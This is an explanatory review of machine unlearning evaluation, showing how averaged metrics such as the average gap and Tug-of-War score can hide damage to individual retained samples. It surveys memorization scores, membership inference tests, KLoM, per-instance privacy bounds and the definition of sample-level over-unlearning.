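# Sample-level over-unlearning: how approximate unlearning damages individual retained data points, and why averages miss it

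## What unlearning is, and how averages became its test

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a model that has already learned from it. Even after the data is deleted from a database, the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) still carry traces of it. The demand for unlearning comes partly from law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", gives people a claim to the erasure of their personal data. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), lists other reasons, including samples that an attacker has poisoned, that have wrong labels or that are out of date.

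The obvious remedy is to drop the data and retrain from scratch, but every request then takes roughly as much computation as the original training. In 2015 Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, gave unlearning its name and described a detector of malicious JavaScript that took more than a day to retrain without one polluted sample, but less than a second to update with their method. Many simple learning algorithms depend on the training data only through a few sums, so their method removes a sample's influence by subtracting its contribution from each sum.

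The influence of particular training data is harder to separate out in deep neural networks, so most unlearning methods for them are approximate. An approximate method may leave some of the unwanted influence in place, which is called under-unlearning. It may also damage what the model learned from data that nobody asked to remove, which is called over-unlearning. Over-unlearning can make the model misclassify a handful of samples that it used to classify correctly, while its accuracy over the whole dataset hardly changes. For years researchers mostly did not measure this damage, partly because of how they scored success.

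### The retrained model as the standard

An unlearning request splits the training data into a forget set, the samples whose influence must be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, so its behaviour shows what successful unlearning should look like. Nearly every evaluation in the field measures some kind of distance from the retrained model.

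There is a complication. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order in which the samples arrive, so two retraining runs on identical data give two slightly different models. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, therefore define the goal as a match between two distributions of models. Write $R$ for a model that comes from retraining and $U$ for one that comes from unlearning. The unlearning method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-close to retraining if, for every set $B$ of possible models,

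$$\Pr[R \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in B] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[U \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R \in B] + \delta .$$

When both numbers are near zero, no test can reliably identify which procedure produced a given model. The method counts as exact unlearning if both are exactly zero.

All the exact methods that Zhao and colleagues knew of for neural networks involve some retraining. The best-known way to reduce it, which Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) describe in a review, is to divide the data into blocks, train a separate sub-model on each block and combine their answers. Deleting a sample then requires retraining only the sub-model that used it. This saves nothing if the forget set includes samples from every block. The scheme also has to be in place before training starts, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment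 Management* that this often rules it out for popular pre-trained models.

Approximate unlearning changes the trained model's parameters to approximate the retrained model with less computation. Its $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are generally unknown, so someone has to run the resulting model to check how closely it matches the retrained one.

### How approximate methods change a model

A few families of methods recur in experiments on over-unlearning. The simplest is to fine-tune the model for a few more passes on the retain set only. This relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned from data it is no longer trained on.

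Gradient ascent is more direct. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the loss on the forget set, which makes the model worse at those samples. Used alone, it tends to badly hurt the model's performance on other data, so a common variant, NegGrad+, also lowers the loss on the retain set.

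Random labelling gives each forget sample a random label and trains the model on these labels. This teaches the model to answer wrongly, which is not quite the same as never having learned the samples, because a model retrained without them will often still classify the easy images correctly.

Influence updates use the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where the parameters would have ended up if the forget samples had carried no weight in training, then move the parameters there. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) write this shift as a gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Computing that inverse exactly takes too much computation for a deep network, so they approximate it.

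Saliency-masked relabelling, or *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), restricts random labelling to part of the network. It first computes how strongly the loss on the forget set responds to each parameter. The method then freezes the parameters for which this response is below a threshold, usually the median, and trains the rest on randomly relabelled forget samples, with a second term in the objective that rewards correct answers on the retain set. Because the mask depends only on the forget set, training can still change a parameter that matters a great deal to a retained sample.

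### Membership inference

To test whether a method has removed a sample's influence, researchers borrowed membership inference from privacy research. It means judging from a model's outputs whether a given sample was in its training data. Wang and colleagues describe it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a sample from the training data or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker, who has access to the model, must say which it is. Most attacks compute a score for the sample and classify it as a member if the score passes a threshold.

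High confidence alone is weak evidence of membership, because a model may be highly confident about an easy picture it has never seen. In stronger attacks, the attacker therefore trains extra models, called shadow models, to learn how outputs on a sample look when it was in the training data and when it was not. The attacker then compares the target model's output with both patterns. The most accurate versions require new shadow models for each sample, and Wang and colleagues object that checking an unlearned model this way can take more computation than the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid.

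Unlearning papers mostly use an attack that takes much less computation. In the version that Zhao and colleagues describe, the evaluator draws equal numbers of samples from the retain set and the test set and trains a small classifier to separate them by the model's confidence. The evaluator then applies this classifier to the forget set and reports the fraction that it labels as never trained on. An unlearned model should match the fraction for a model retrained without the forget set, which can be far below 100%. In the main image experiment of Fan and colleagues, the attack labelled only 12.88% of the forget images as unseen by the retrained models, although those models had never seen any of them. It labelled the rest as training data because they looked so much like the images that remained.

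Note what happens to the retained samples here. They help to train the attack, and nobody reports a result for them.

### From agreement to accuracy

The first measure of success, which Cao and Yang called completeness, was stricter than most later measures in one respect, because it compared predictions on individual inputs. Completeness is the share of inputs in a representative test set on which the unlearned system and the retrained system give the same prediction, right or wrong. If both systems call a harmless file malicious, that counts as agreement. Cao and Yang reported 100% completeness for three of their four systems and 99.4% for the fourth, a spam filter. The result depends on how representative the test set is, and where training is random, Cao and Yang accept agreement with any one of the possible retrained systems.

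Completeness compares the two systems' answers on each input before averaging, though it uses test inputs rather than retained training samples. Later work on image classifiers mostly dropped this input-by-input comparison. Jia and colleagues gathered earlier practice into a "full-stack" evaluation, which measured accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, a membership attack on the forget set, and running time. They rightly insisted that the aim is to come close to the retrained model and that a higher value is not necessarily better. But they scored each model separately and then subtracted one overall score from the other.

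Fan and colleagues combined the four measures other than running time into a single figure, the average gap. It is the absolute difference between the unlearned model and the retrained one on each measure, averaged over the four. The table gives their results for five methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after a request to forget a random tenth of the training images. All figures are in percentage points, averaged over ten trials.

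| Method | Forget accuracy gap | Retain accuracy gap | Test accuracy gap | Membership gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 4.61 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 10.19 | 3.78 |
| Random labels | 2.37 | 0.33 | 1.43 | 24.47 | 7.15 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.56 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 11.18 | 4.12 |
| Influence update | 4.17 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 10.21 | 4.06 |
| SalUn | 2.39 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 1.51 | 1.15 |

SalUn wins clearly, almost entirely because of the membership column, where the methods differ by more than twenty points. They differ by less than one point in the retain column, so how a method treats the retained data has almost no effect on the ranking.

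A 2023 competition at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, measured forgetting more carefully, one sample at a time, but still used an average for the retained data. Its 1,121 teams had to make a model that guesses people's ages from photographs forget some of those people. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) explains that the organisers produced many unlearned models and many retrained ones, and measured for each forgotten photograph how easily an attacker could tell the two groups apart from their outputs. They did this because two methods with similar overall $\varepsilon$ can behave very differently on many individual examples. The final score multiplied this forgetting quality by two ratios, the unlearned model's accuracy over the retrained model's on the retain set, and the same on the test set. The organisers' reason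 for scoring forgotten samples individually would seem to apply equally to retained ones.

That score inspired the Tug-of-War score (ToW) of Zhao and colleagues, which is now common. Let $a(\theta, D)$ be the accuracy of a model with parameters $\theta$ on a dataset $D$, let $\theta^u$ and $\theta^r$ be the unlearned and retrained models, and let $S$, $R$ and $T$ be the forget, retain and test sets. Then

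$$\mathrm{ToW} = \prod_{D \in \{S,\,R,\,T\}} \bigl(1 - |a(\theta^u, D) - a(\theta^r, D)|\bigr).$$

The ToW score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all three accuracies match those of retraining. On one deliberately hard forget set of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the retrained model scored 77.3% on the forget set, 100.0% on the retain set and 83.7% on the test set. A fine-tuned model scored 81.3%, 98.4% and 79.8%. The gaps of 4.0, 1.6 and 3.9 points give a ToW of $0.960 \times 0.984 \times 0.961 \approx 0.908$. In the same test, SalUn kept 99.97% accuracy on the retain set, but its accuracy on the forget set fell to 40.7%, far below retraining, and its ToW was only 0.618. The advantage of multiplying is that a method cannot make up for one bad failure with two good results. However, a single ToW value does not show which of the three sets caused a low score.

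*Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative version that divides each gap by the retrained model's value. The 4.0-point gap above would then count as 5.2%, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. The relative version also works for language models, where accuracy is replaced by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

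These habits have lasted. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) still describes the usual evaluation as predictive performance on forget and retain data, plus membership tests. *The Unseen Threat* (2026), which studies what knowledge of slightly altered inputs remains in unlearned models, reports the usual accuracies and the average gap. There are exceptions, such as *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026), which adds a separate accuracy for retained samples that resemble the forgotten ones. This is also an average, but over a much better-chosen group.

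### What an average can hide

Approximate unlearning can damage many individual samples while barely changing these scores. Suppose a retain set has 10,000 samples, of which the retrained model classifies 9,900 correctly. The set includes 100 pictures of one unusual breed of dog, and the retrained model gets 99 of them right. After approximate unlearning, the model gets only 59 of the dogs right, and all its other answers stay the same. Its accuracy on the retain set is 98.6%, compared with 99% for the retrained model. The retrained model classifies the 40 lost pictures correctly, so the approximate method caused these errors.

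Accuracy on the dogs has dropped by 40 points, but accuracy on the whole retain set has dropped only from 99.0% to 98.6%, because the average dilutes 40 lost answers across 10,000 samples. If nothing else differs from retraining, the average gap rises by a tenth of a point and ToW falls from 1 to 0.996. In the table, SalUn has the best overall result and a similar retain gap of 0.38. On a dataset of CIFAR-10's size, that is more than 150 retained images that the retrained model gets right and the unlearned model gets wrong. The published accuracy would be the same whether these images were scattered evenly across the ten classes, which would be little cause for worry, or were near-copies of one another.

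If 40 other retained samples change from wrong to right, the model again has 9,900 correct answers, retain accuracy returns to 99.0%, and the gap to retraining is zero. The gains cancel the losses in the average, but the dogs are still misclassified. Cao and Yang's completeness avoids this cancellation because it counts every answer that differs from the retrained model's. On the same retain set, 80 answers would differ, and completeness would be 99.2%. Few readers would find that figure alarming, because the 80 changes are diluted among 10,000 samples.

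Cancellation requires the unlearned model to correct old errors, and there are often hardly any to correct on training data. In the experiment behind the table, the retrained model classified 100.00% of the retained images correctly, to two decimal places, so there were almost no errors to correct. It classified 94.26% of the test images correctly, leaving 574 errors per 10,000 images whose correction could offset new errors. Retain accuracy can be lower, as in one small experiment in *The Unseen Threat*, where the retrained model reached only 97.44% on its own retain set. But cancellation is generally a bigger concern for test accuracy than for retain accuracy.

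Accuracy can hide a loss of confidence through thresholding, because it counts a prediction as right whenever the correct label has the highest probability, whatever the margin. Suppose the model's confidence in the right answer for a retained picture falls from 0.99 to 0.55. No other label can have more than 0.45, so the answer is still correct and accuracy does not change. But the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of that confidence, rises from 0.010 to 0.598, about sixty times as high. When the model has fitted its training data almost perfectly, each sample starts with confidence near 1 and can lose nearly half of it before the answer flips. Whether this loss of confidence is harmful depends on the use. It will change the behaviour of a system that acts on the probability, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a human, but a person who receives only the label will not notice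 it.

Averaging the loss instead of the accuracy solves the thresholding problem but not dilution. If the probability assigned to the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.55 on 100 samples in 10,000 and stays at 0.99 on the rest, the mean loss rises from 0.010 to 0.016. An evaluator who knew the original mean precisely might question the increase, but without that figure, 0.016 looks like an excellent fit.

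Membership tests on the forgotten data have the same weakness. Papers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) warns that this figure can hide a small set of examples that the attack identifies with confidence. Luo and colleagues found a related problem after training 502 models for a stress test. Every deletion was genuine, because they had retrained without the sample, but many went undetected at a fixed false-alarm rate even though the mean AUC was better than chance.

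In 2025, Wang and colleagues coined the term "sample-level over-unlearning" for disproportionate damage to some retained samples, and warned that aggregate evaluation may mask it.

### The case for averages

Averages are still useful, and people had good reasons to adopt them. Measuring retain accuracy takes only one pass over the data with one unlearned model, while Xiao and colleagues put the compute needed to estimate each sample's expected behaviour with shadow models at tens of ordinary training runs. Averages can also be very steady. Over the ten trials of Fan and colleagues, retain accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.08 points for fine-tuned models and 0.12 for SalUn. A single sample near the boundary between two classes is much less steady, since its predicted class may change by chance from one retraining run to the next.

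Above all, averages reveal a general collapse. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, random labelling left the model with 76.8% accuracy on the retain set, compared with 99.96% after retraining, and 57.2% on the test set, compared with 73.3%. These averages are enough to reject the model without a per-sample audit. Retain accuracy can even distinguish between methods when more elaborate measures cannot. *RULER* (2026), a study of whether traces of deleted data survive in a model's internal representations, compared four unlearning methods and could not separate any two of them by membership-attack accuracy or by its two representation measures, but the methods did differ in retain accuracy.

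Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy may miss finer details, so they also checked their averages by counting the examples on which the unlearned and retrained models gave different predictions. They reported a rate of about 3% to 5% when the forget set consisted of images that a model can classify without having trained on them, and about 7% to 15% when it consisted of images that a model has to memorize. For most methods the rate rose where ToW fell, which they took as support for ToW. This is reasonable support for using ToW to judge how hard a request is, but the disagreement rate is also an average. A rate of 5% could mean that the changes are spread evenly across the dataset, or that they include every picture of one person.

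## Early signs that unlearning treats examples differently, 2020 to 2024

A trained model depends on some of its training samples much more than on others, and there was a way to measure this before anyone applied it to unlearning. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, which appeared at a conference in 2020, gave every training sample a memorization score: the fall in the probability of a correct answer on that sample when training leaves it out. For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and a sample with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

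$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $h$ is a trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without sample $i$.

Suppose 100 models train on all the data and 98 of them correctly label a photograph of a rare bird. Another 100 models train without that photograph, and 21 of them label it correctly. The photograph's memorization score is the difference, $0.98-0.21=0.77$. For a photograph of an ordinary pigeon, the counts might be 100 and 97, which gives a score of 0.03. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

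Rare samples score high because the model can learn little about them from the rest of the data. Feldman describes each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few are common and a long tail are rare, so a large dataset will contain some subpopulations with only one example. One example isn't enough to predict whether more of the same kind will appear later, so the learner does best to memorize all such examples. In one calculation with 50,000 samples and a typical long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the samples are the only example of their subpopulation, and a learner that fails to fit them does about seven percentage points worse than the best possible one.

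Feldman's score, though not developed for unlearning, suggests which retained samples might be fragile. If the model gets the rare bird right only because it fitted that photograph, an update that disturbs the fit may make the model get it wrong, and there are no similar pictures to help restore the correct answer. But *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that two near-identical samples, unlike anything else in the dataset, will both score low even if the model has memorized them, because the model can still learn the answer from one when the other is removed. A deletion request may well cover one of the two and leave the other in the retain set.

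### Over-unlearning as an attack

An early use of the word "over-unlearning" comes from a security paper, *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), where it means that a model loses more information than a deletion request should remove. In the paper's scenario, a company runs a model in the cloud and handles deletion requests from people whose data helped to train it. The company does not hold the original training data, so it relies on the samples that users submit. A malicious user can deliberately cause over-unlearning by submitting samples altered to carry extra information, which an approximate method then removes as well. Hu and colleagues tested two such attacks on several datasets, model designs and unlearning methods. Both could seriously harm the model's performance, although the user had no access to its internals.

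In the rest of the literature, the damage occurs without an attacker. The deletion request is legitimate, the forget set contains unaltered training samples, and the harm comes from how the method changes the parameters. The two problems also call for different checks. An attacker who wants to ruin a service aims for a large drop in performance, which an ordinary accuracy test has a good chance of catching. Accidental damage may affect only a few retained samples, which the same test could miss, and verifying every submitted sample would not prevent it.

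### A membership test for each example

The usual membership attack applies a single rule to every example, although some are much easier to learn than others. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) replaced this attack with U-LiRA, which fits a separate test to each example. Two other groups had already adapted similar attacks to unlearning.

The evaluator trains two groups of shadow models for an example. One group learned the example and then unlearned it, and the other never saw it. For each model the evaluator takes the probability $p$ of the correct label and converts it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. The evaluator then fits a normal curve to each group, with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$ for the models that unlearned the example, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ for those that never saw it.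 If the model under test gives the value $o$, the estimated probability that it once trained on the example is

$$p_{\text{member}} = \frac{\mathcal N(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal N(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal N(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}.$$

After perfect unlearning the two curves coincide and the probability is one half.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, and made each network unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images from one class. This produced 10,240 unlearned models for each unlearning method. They used half of these as shadow models, which gave each of the 5,000 images in the class 128 shadow models of each kind.

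Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best ordinary attack were each right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two strongest unlearning methods, the sparsity method of Jia and colleagues and SCRUB, reduced the ordinary attack's accuracy to below 55%. SCRUB trains a model to differ from the original model in its outputs on the forget set and match it on the retain set. Against both methods, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the ordinary attack's. The ordinary attack still ranked the unlearning methods in roughly the same order as U-LiRA, so it is of some use for choosing between them. But under every method, some of the forgotten images became easier to identify after unlearning than before.

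Hayes and colleagues also looked at the retain set, which they said the field normally ignored because anyone worried about privacy could ask for deletion. Under NegGrad+, the attack did better after unlearning on nearly 70% of the retained images. This is closer to the opposite of over-unlearning, because the attack improves when a model fits an image more tightly, and NegGrad+ trains further on the retain set. The people whose data is retained lose privacy as a result. However, the experiment compared each model with itself before unlearning rather than with a retrained model. Earlier work had found that removing some samples can expose others, so retraining might have exposed some of the same images.

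A second experiment came closer to the problem of damage. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 they had written for the experiment, 100 of which were strings of random characters. When they tried to remove the strings by further training on the other data, the strings were hardest to detect after two passes. Detection then became easier, and by the tenth pass the attack did as well as it had before unlearning, because the model's loss on the strings had become so extreme that the attack could detect them from it. Hayes and colleagues call this over-unlearning as well, but it affects the samples being forgotten, so "overshooting" is a clearer name.

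Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent over-unlearning by dropping each string from the updates once the model gave it as low a probability as a model not trained on it would. Many of the dropped strings still became less likely, and the attack was still right more than 75% of the time. They suspect that the model was learning to give a high loss to any random string. These strings were all forget samples, but retained samples could also be at risk, because the result shows that updates on some samples can keep changing similar samples that are no longer included in the updates.

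### Memorization and entanglement

If samples differ this much, some deletion requests should be harder than others. Zhao and colleagues tested this with forget sets of 3,000 images, chosen to isolate one property at a time.

Zhao and colleagues compared unlearning on images with the lowest Feldman memorization scores, scores nearest 0.5, and the highest scores. For most methods, the more memorized the images were, the harder they were to unlearn. A model's output on a barely memorized image is much the same whether or not it trained on that image, so even the unchanged original model came close to matching a retrained one. Random labelling and SalUn showed the reverse pattern. They pushed accuracy on the least memorized images well below that of a retrained model, which Zhao and colleagues call "overforgetting".

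They then took a mixed forget set, with a third from each level of memorization, and used SalUn to unlearn the three groups one after another. On CIFAR-10 this raised SalUn's ToW score from 0.731 to 0.887. A random split into three gave only 0.727, so the improvement came from grouping samples by memorization and not from working in smaller steps. The best result, 0.965, came from leaving the least memorized third alone, fine-tuning to remove the middle third and using SalUn only on the most memorized. This is good evidence that a single treatment does not suit every forget sample.

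The other property was entanglement, meaning how far the forget and retain sets overlap in the model's internal representation. Write $\varphi_i$ for the vector that the network computes for sample $i$ just before its final layer, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ for the average vectors of the retain set $R$ and forget set $S$, and $\mu$ for the average over all the training data. The entanglement score is

$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}(\varphi_i-\mu_R)^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}(\varphi_j-\mu_S)^2}{\frac12\left((\mu_R-\mu)^2+(\mu_S-\mu)^2\right)}.$$

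Entanglement between the forget set and the retained set is high when both are widely spread and their centres lie close together. The three CIFAR-10 forget sets had average entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method did worse at high entanglement than at low, with the largest drops for random labelling and SalUn.

Zhao and colleagues give an explanation that comes very close to describing sample-level over-unlearning. If a forget image and a retained image are near neighbours in the representation, training the model to confidently call the first a frog will tend to make it call the second a frog too. This hypothesis is plausible, but it concerns pairs of images, and ToW measures whole sets. The entanglement score has the same limitation. A forget set drawn at random has almost the same centre as the retain set, so its score will be very high whether or not any particular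 retained image has a close neighbour in it. Later experiments measured resemblance sample by sample.

### The missing targets problem

Hayes and colleagues could give each random string a stopping point only because they had trained models that never saw it. In practice nobody has those models. A method such as gradient ascent should raise the loss on a forget sample only until it equals the loss a retrained model would have, but that value is unknown. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the "missing targets" problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*.

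The right point to stop unlearning also differs from sample to sample. A forget set might contain two photographs, each with a starting loss of 0.01. One resembles many retained pictures, so a retrained model would have a loss of 0.05 on it. The other is unlike any retained picture, and a retrained model would have a loss of 3.0. If the method stops when the first photograph reaches its target, the second is still almost fully memorized. If it continues until the second reaches its target, it will probably have pushed the first one's loss far too high. Georgiev and colleagues followed individual CIFAR-10 images through a run of SCRUB and found that the model's outputs matched those of retrained models at different times for different images, and for many images then moved away again.

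The problem of missing targets also applies to retained samples. If the forget set contains pictures that helped the model with a certain retained picture, retraining without them would raise the loss on that picture too. Such an increase is not damage in itself, and a method that prevents it departs from retraining. Yet most methods try to keep the loss on the retain set low, as though it should never rise. Conversely, the loss on some forgotten data may stay low even after retraining. In a plain-language account of the work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues imagine a language model that must forget the Harry Potter books. Some sentences in the books, such as one about a man who makes telephone calls and shouts, could come from almost any novel. Even after perfect unlearning, the model might still be able to produce such a sentence because it had learned how from other texts.

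To measure how far a method misses these targets, Georgiev and colleagues introduced KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins". The margin is roughly how far the model's score for the correct class exceeds its scores for the others. For each sample, the evaluator collects margins from 100 retrained models and 100 unlearned ones, sorts them into 20 bins and compares the two histograms. If $p_b$ is the share of retrained models in bin $b$ and $q_b$ the share of unlearned models,

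$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x)=\sum_b p_b \ln\frac{p_b}{q_b}.$$

Suppose the retrained models split evenly between two bins, while 90% of the unlearned models fall in the first and 10% in the second. KLoM is then $0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51$. A perfect match gives 0. Because the evaluator replaces an empty bin with a share of $10^{-5}$, two histograms with no overlap score about 12.

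Georgiev and colleagues applied KLoM to forget, retain and validation samples, and reported the 95th percentile of each group as well as an overall average. Of the 2024 tests described here, this came closest to an audit of individual retained samples, and it used the right standard because it compared each sample with retraining. But about 2,500 of CIFAR-10's retained images lie beyond the 95th percentile, and the figure does not show which ones they are or whether they resemble each other. KLoM also does not show the direction of a change, so a retained image that the model now fits too tightly can score the same as one it has forgotten.

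The unlearning method of Georgiev and colleagues first predicts what a retrained model would output on each sample, then fine-tunes the model towards those predictions. For their main results, they made the predictions by training 20,000 models on random halves of the data and estimating how much each training sample influences the output on every other. They also tried using only each sample's influence on itself, which is essentially Feldman's score. This worked just as well for a random forget set but clearly worse for a set of related images, particularly on the worst-predicted samples, because it ignored how similar images improve the model's predictions on each other. Even the full method did poorly on a minority of samples, and its outputs differed most from those of retrained models in the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had undone some of the original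 overfitting there.

### Why some samples take longer to unlearn

A theoretical account of these differences arrived a year later. Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, start from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the outcome of a computation. The usual guarantees assume the worst case and give every sample the same limit. Sepahvand and colleagues give each sample its own, the per-instance privacy loss $P(x,\alpha)$. It is an upper bound on the Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$, a measure of distance between two probability distributions:

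$$D_\alpha\bigl(\nu_{D}\,\|\,\nu_{D\setminus\{x\}}\bigr)\le P(x,\alpha),$$

where $\nu_D$ is the distribution of models that training on dataset $D$ produces, $\nu_{D\setminus\{x\}}$ is the distribution without sample $x$, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the measure weighs rare outcomes. Feldman's score compares the same two situations, but only by the model's answer on $x$. The privacy loss covers all the parameters. It can also be much cheaper to estimate, because it depends on the size of the sample's gradient during training, that is, on how hard the sample pulls on the parameters at each step.

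The theory covers training with deliberately added noise, followed by noisy fine-tuning on the retain set. To bring the model within a distance $\delta$ of retraining, it is enough to take

$$k \ge a\,\ln\frac{b\,P(x,4\alpha)+c}{\delta-\varepsilon}$$

steps, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on $\alpha$ and the training set-up, and $\varepsilon$ is a small error that further steps do not remove. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the privacy loss, so a sample with ten times the loss needs at most about $2.3a$ extra steps. In experiments, the privacy losses also predicted which samples would take longer under ordinary fine-tuning, with no added noise.

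This explains part of the missing targets problem, since the same number of steps cannot be right for samples with very different privacy losses. It explains less about collateral damage, because the bound covers a single deleted sample and limits how far the whole model can be from a retrained one, without tracking the effect on each retained picture. Sepahvand and colleagues also tried existing bounds for groups of samples and found them too loose to separate forget sets that clearly needed different numbers of steps.

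### Passing the test with a ruined model

Much of this work examined the forget set far more closely than the retain set. Zhao and colleagues scored the memorization of the images they deleted, and U-LiRA's main results concern forgotten images. A badly damaged model can pass tests that cover only the forget set.

Georgiev and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an unlearning method produces a model that gives the same output for every input. U-LiRA, which tests whether forgotten samples can be distinguished from samples the model never saw, can then do no better than guessing. The result is 50%, which counts as a perfect score even though the model is useless. Similarly, when they raised the learning rate of gradient ascent in practice, its U-LiRA score became nearly perfect while validation accuracy fell by about 20%.

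KLoM can fail in the same way if the evaluator measures it only on forgotten samples. In one comparison, Georgiev and colleagues chose the settings for each method that gave the best KLoM result on the forget set. For one of nine CIFAR-10 forget sets, the settings chosen for gradient ascent produced a model with 10.92% accuracy, about the same as guessing among ten classes, while retrained models reached 88.46%. Measuring KLoM on the retained samples would have revealed the damage.

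The gap remained in May 2026, when Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, used a per-sample audit that covers only forget data. A forget sample passes if the unlearned model's output on it is closer to the retrained model's output than to the original model's. Dine and Furon report that gradient ascent does well overall on this audit even though it destroys the model. They warn that the audit is weaker than U-LiRA and does not guarantee privacy.

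This can happen because the audit only checks whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. For example, in a two-class problem, the original model might give the correct label a probability of 0.99, the retrained model 0.60 and the unlearned model 0.001. By the KL divergence that Dine and Furon use, the unlearned model is 3.47 from the retrained model and 6.78 from the original. The sample therefore passes, even though the unlearned model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.999.

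Gradient ascent did poorly in one of Dine and Furon's tests, in which a classifier that separated vehicles from animals had to forget the aeroplanes and every method had a tenth of the retraining time. It passed on only 17.0% of the forgotten images, and its test accuracy was 60.8%, against 95.8% for retraining. SalUn passed on 56.0% of the forgotten images, even though it classified only 0.8% of them correctly, against 59.1% for the retrained model. One of Dine and Furon's own methods came much closer to retraining, with 61.9% classified correctly, but its pass rate was only slightly higher than SalUn's, at 59.3%.

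## Over-unlearning defined and audited for single samples, 2024 to 2025

A ruined model can pass a test that covers only forgotten samples, so a fuller audit needs a score that also applies to retained samples. Wang and colleagues defined such a score in the paper that coined the term "sample-level over-unlearning". They posted the first version in March 2024 and published the final one in June 2025.

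They start by distinguishing two ways a model can get a sample right. It may generalize, finding the answer from what it learned about other samples, or it may have fitted that particular sample during training. The same contrast underlies Feldman's memorization score.

The membership score rates a model's behaviour on a sample from 0, where the model relies on generalization alone, to 1, where it still fits the sample fully.

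### The definitions

Let $s_i$ be the membership score of training sample $i$ after unlearning. Wang and colleagues define the two failures as follows:

- A forget sample undergoes under-unlearning if $s_i > 0$, because it still influences the model.
- A retained sample suffers over-unlearning if $s_i < 1$, because unlearning has suppressed some of the model's fit to it.

Both failures can occur in the same model because they concern different samples. Only a loss of fit counts as over-unlearning, so the term excludes cases where the model comes to fit a retained sample more tightly, as happened under NegGrad+ in Hayes and colleagues' experiment.

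Taken literally, the definitions cover almost every sample, because hardly any real score is exactly 0 or 1. In practice, the audit therefore uses two thresholds. The auditor estimates each sample's score as $\hat s_i$ and reports a risk of under-unlearning if a forget sample's estimate is above $\delta_1$, a number near 0. A retained sample is at risk of over-unlearning if its estimate is below $\delta_2$, a number near 1.

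The formal definition does not require the damage to be uneven. A method that lowered every retained sample's score from 1 to 0.95 would over-unlearn all of them equally. "Disproportionately" appears only in the paper's informal description of sample-level over-unlearning, so an auditor looking for disproportionate damage has to compare the retained samples' scores with one another.

The definition also fixes the two ends of the scale but gives no formula for the scores between them. Even the model's owner cannot observe the true score, so an estimate of 0.7 for a retained sample may mean that unlearning damaged the sample or that the audit misjudged it. This ambiguity causes much of the difficulty in interpreting the results below.

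### Why yes-or-no tests fall short

Wang and colleagues argue that membership inference suits exact unlearning because, after retraining, each sample either was in the training data or was not. An approximate update starts from a model trained on every sample, so each sample's influence can remain to varying degrees. For example, if the model's fit to a retained photograph fell by a third, an attack could only classify the photograph as a member, which would hide the damage, or as a non-member, which would overstate it.

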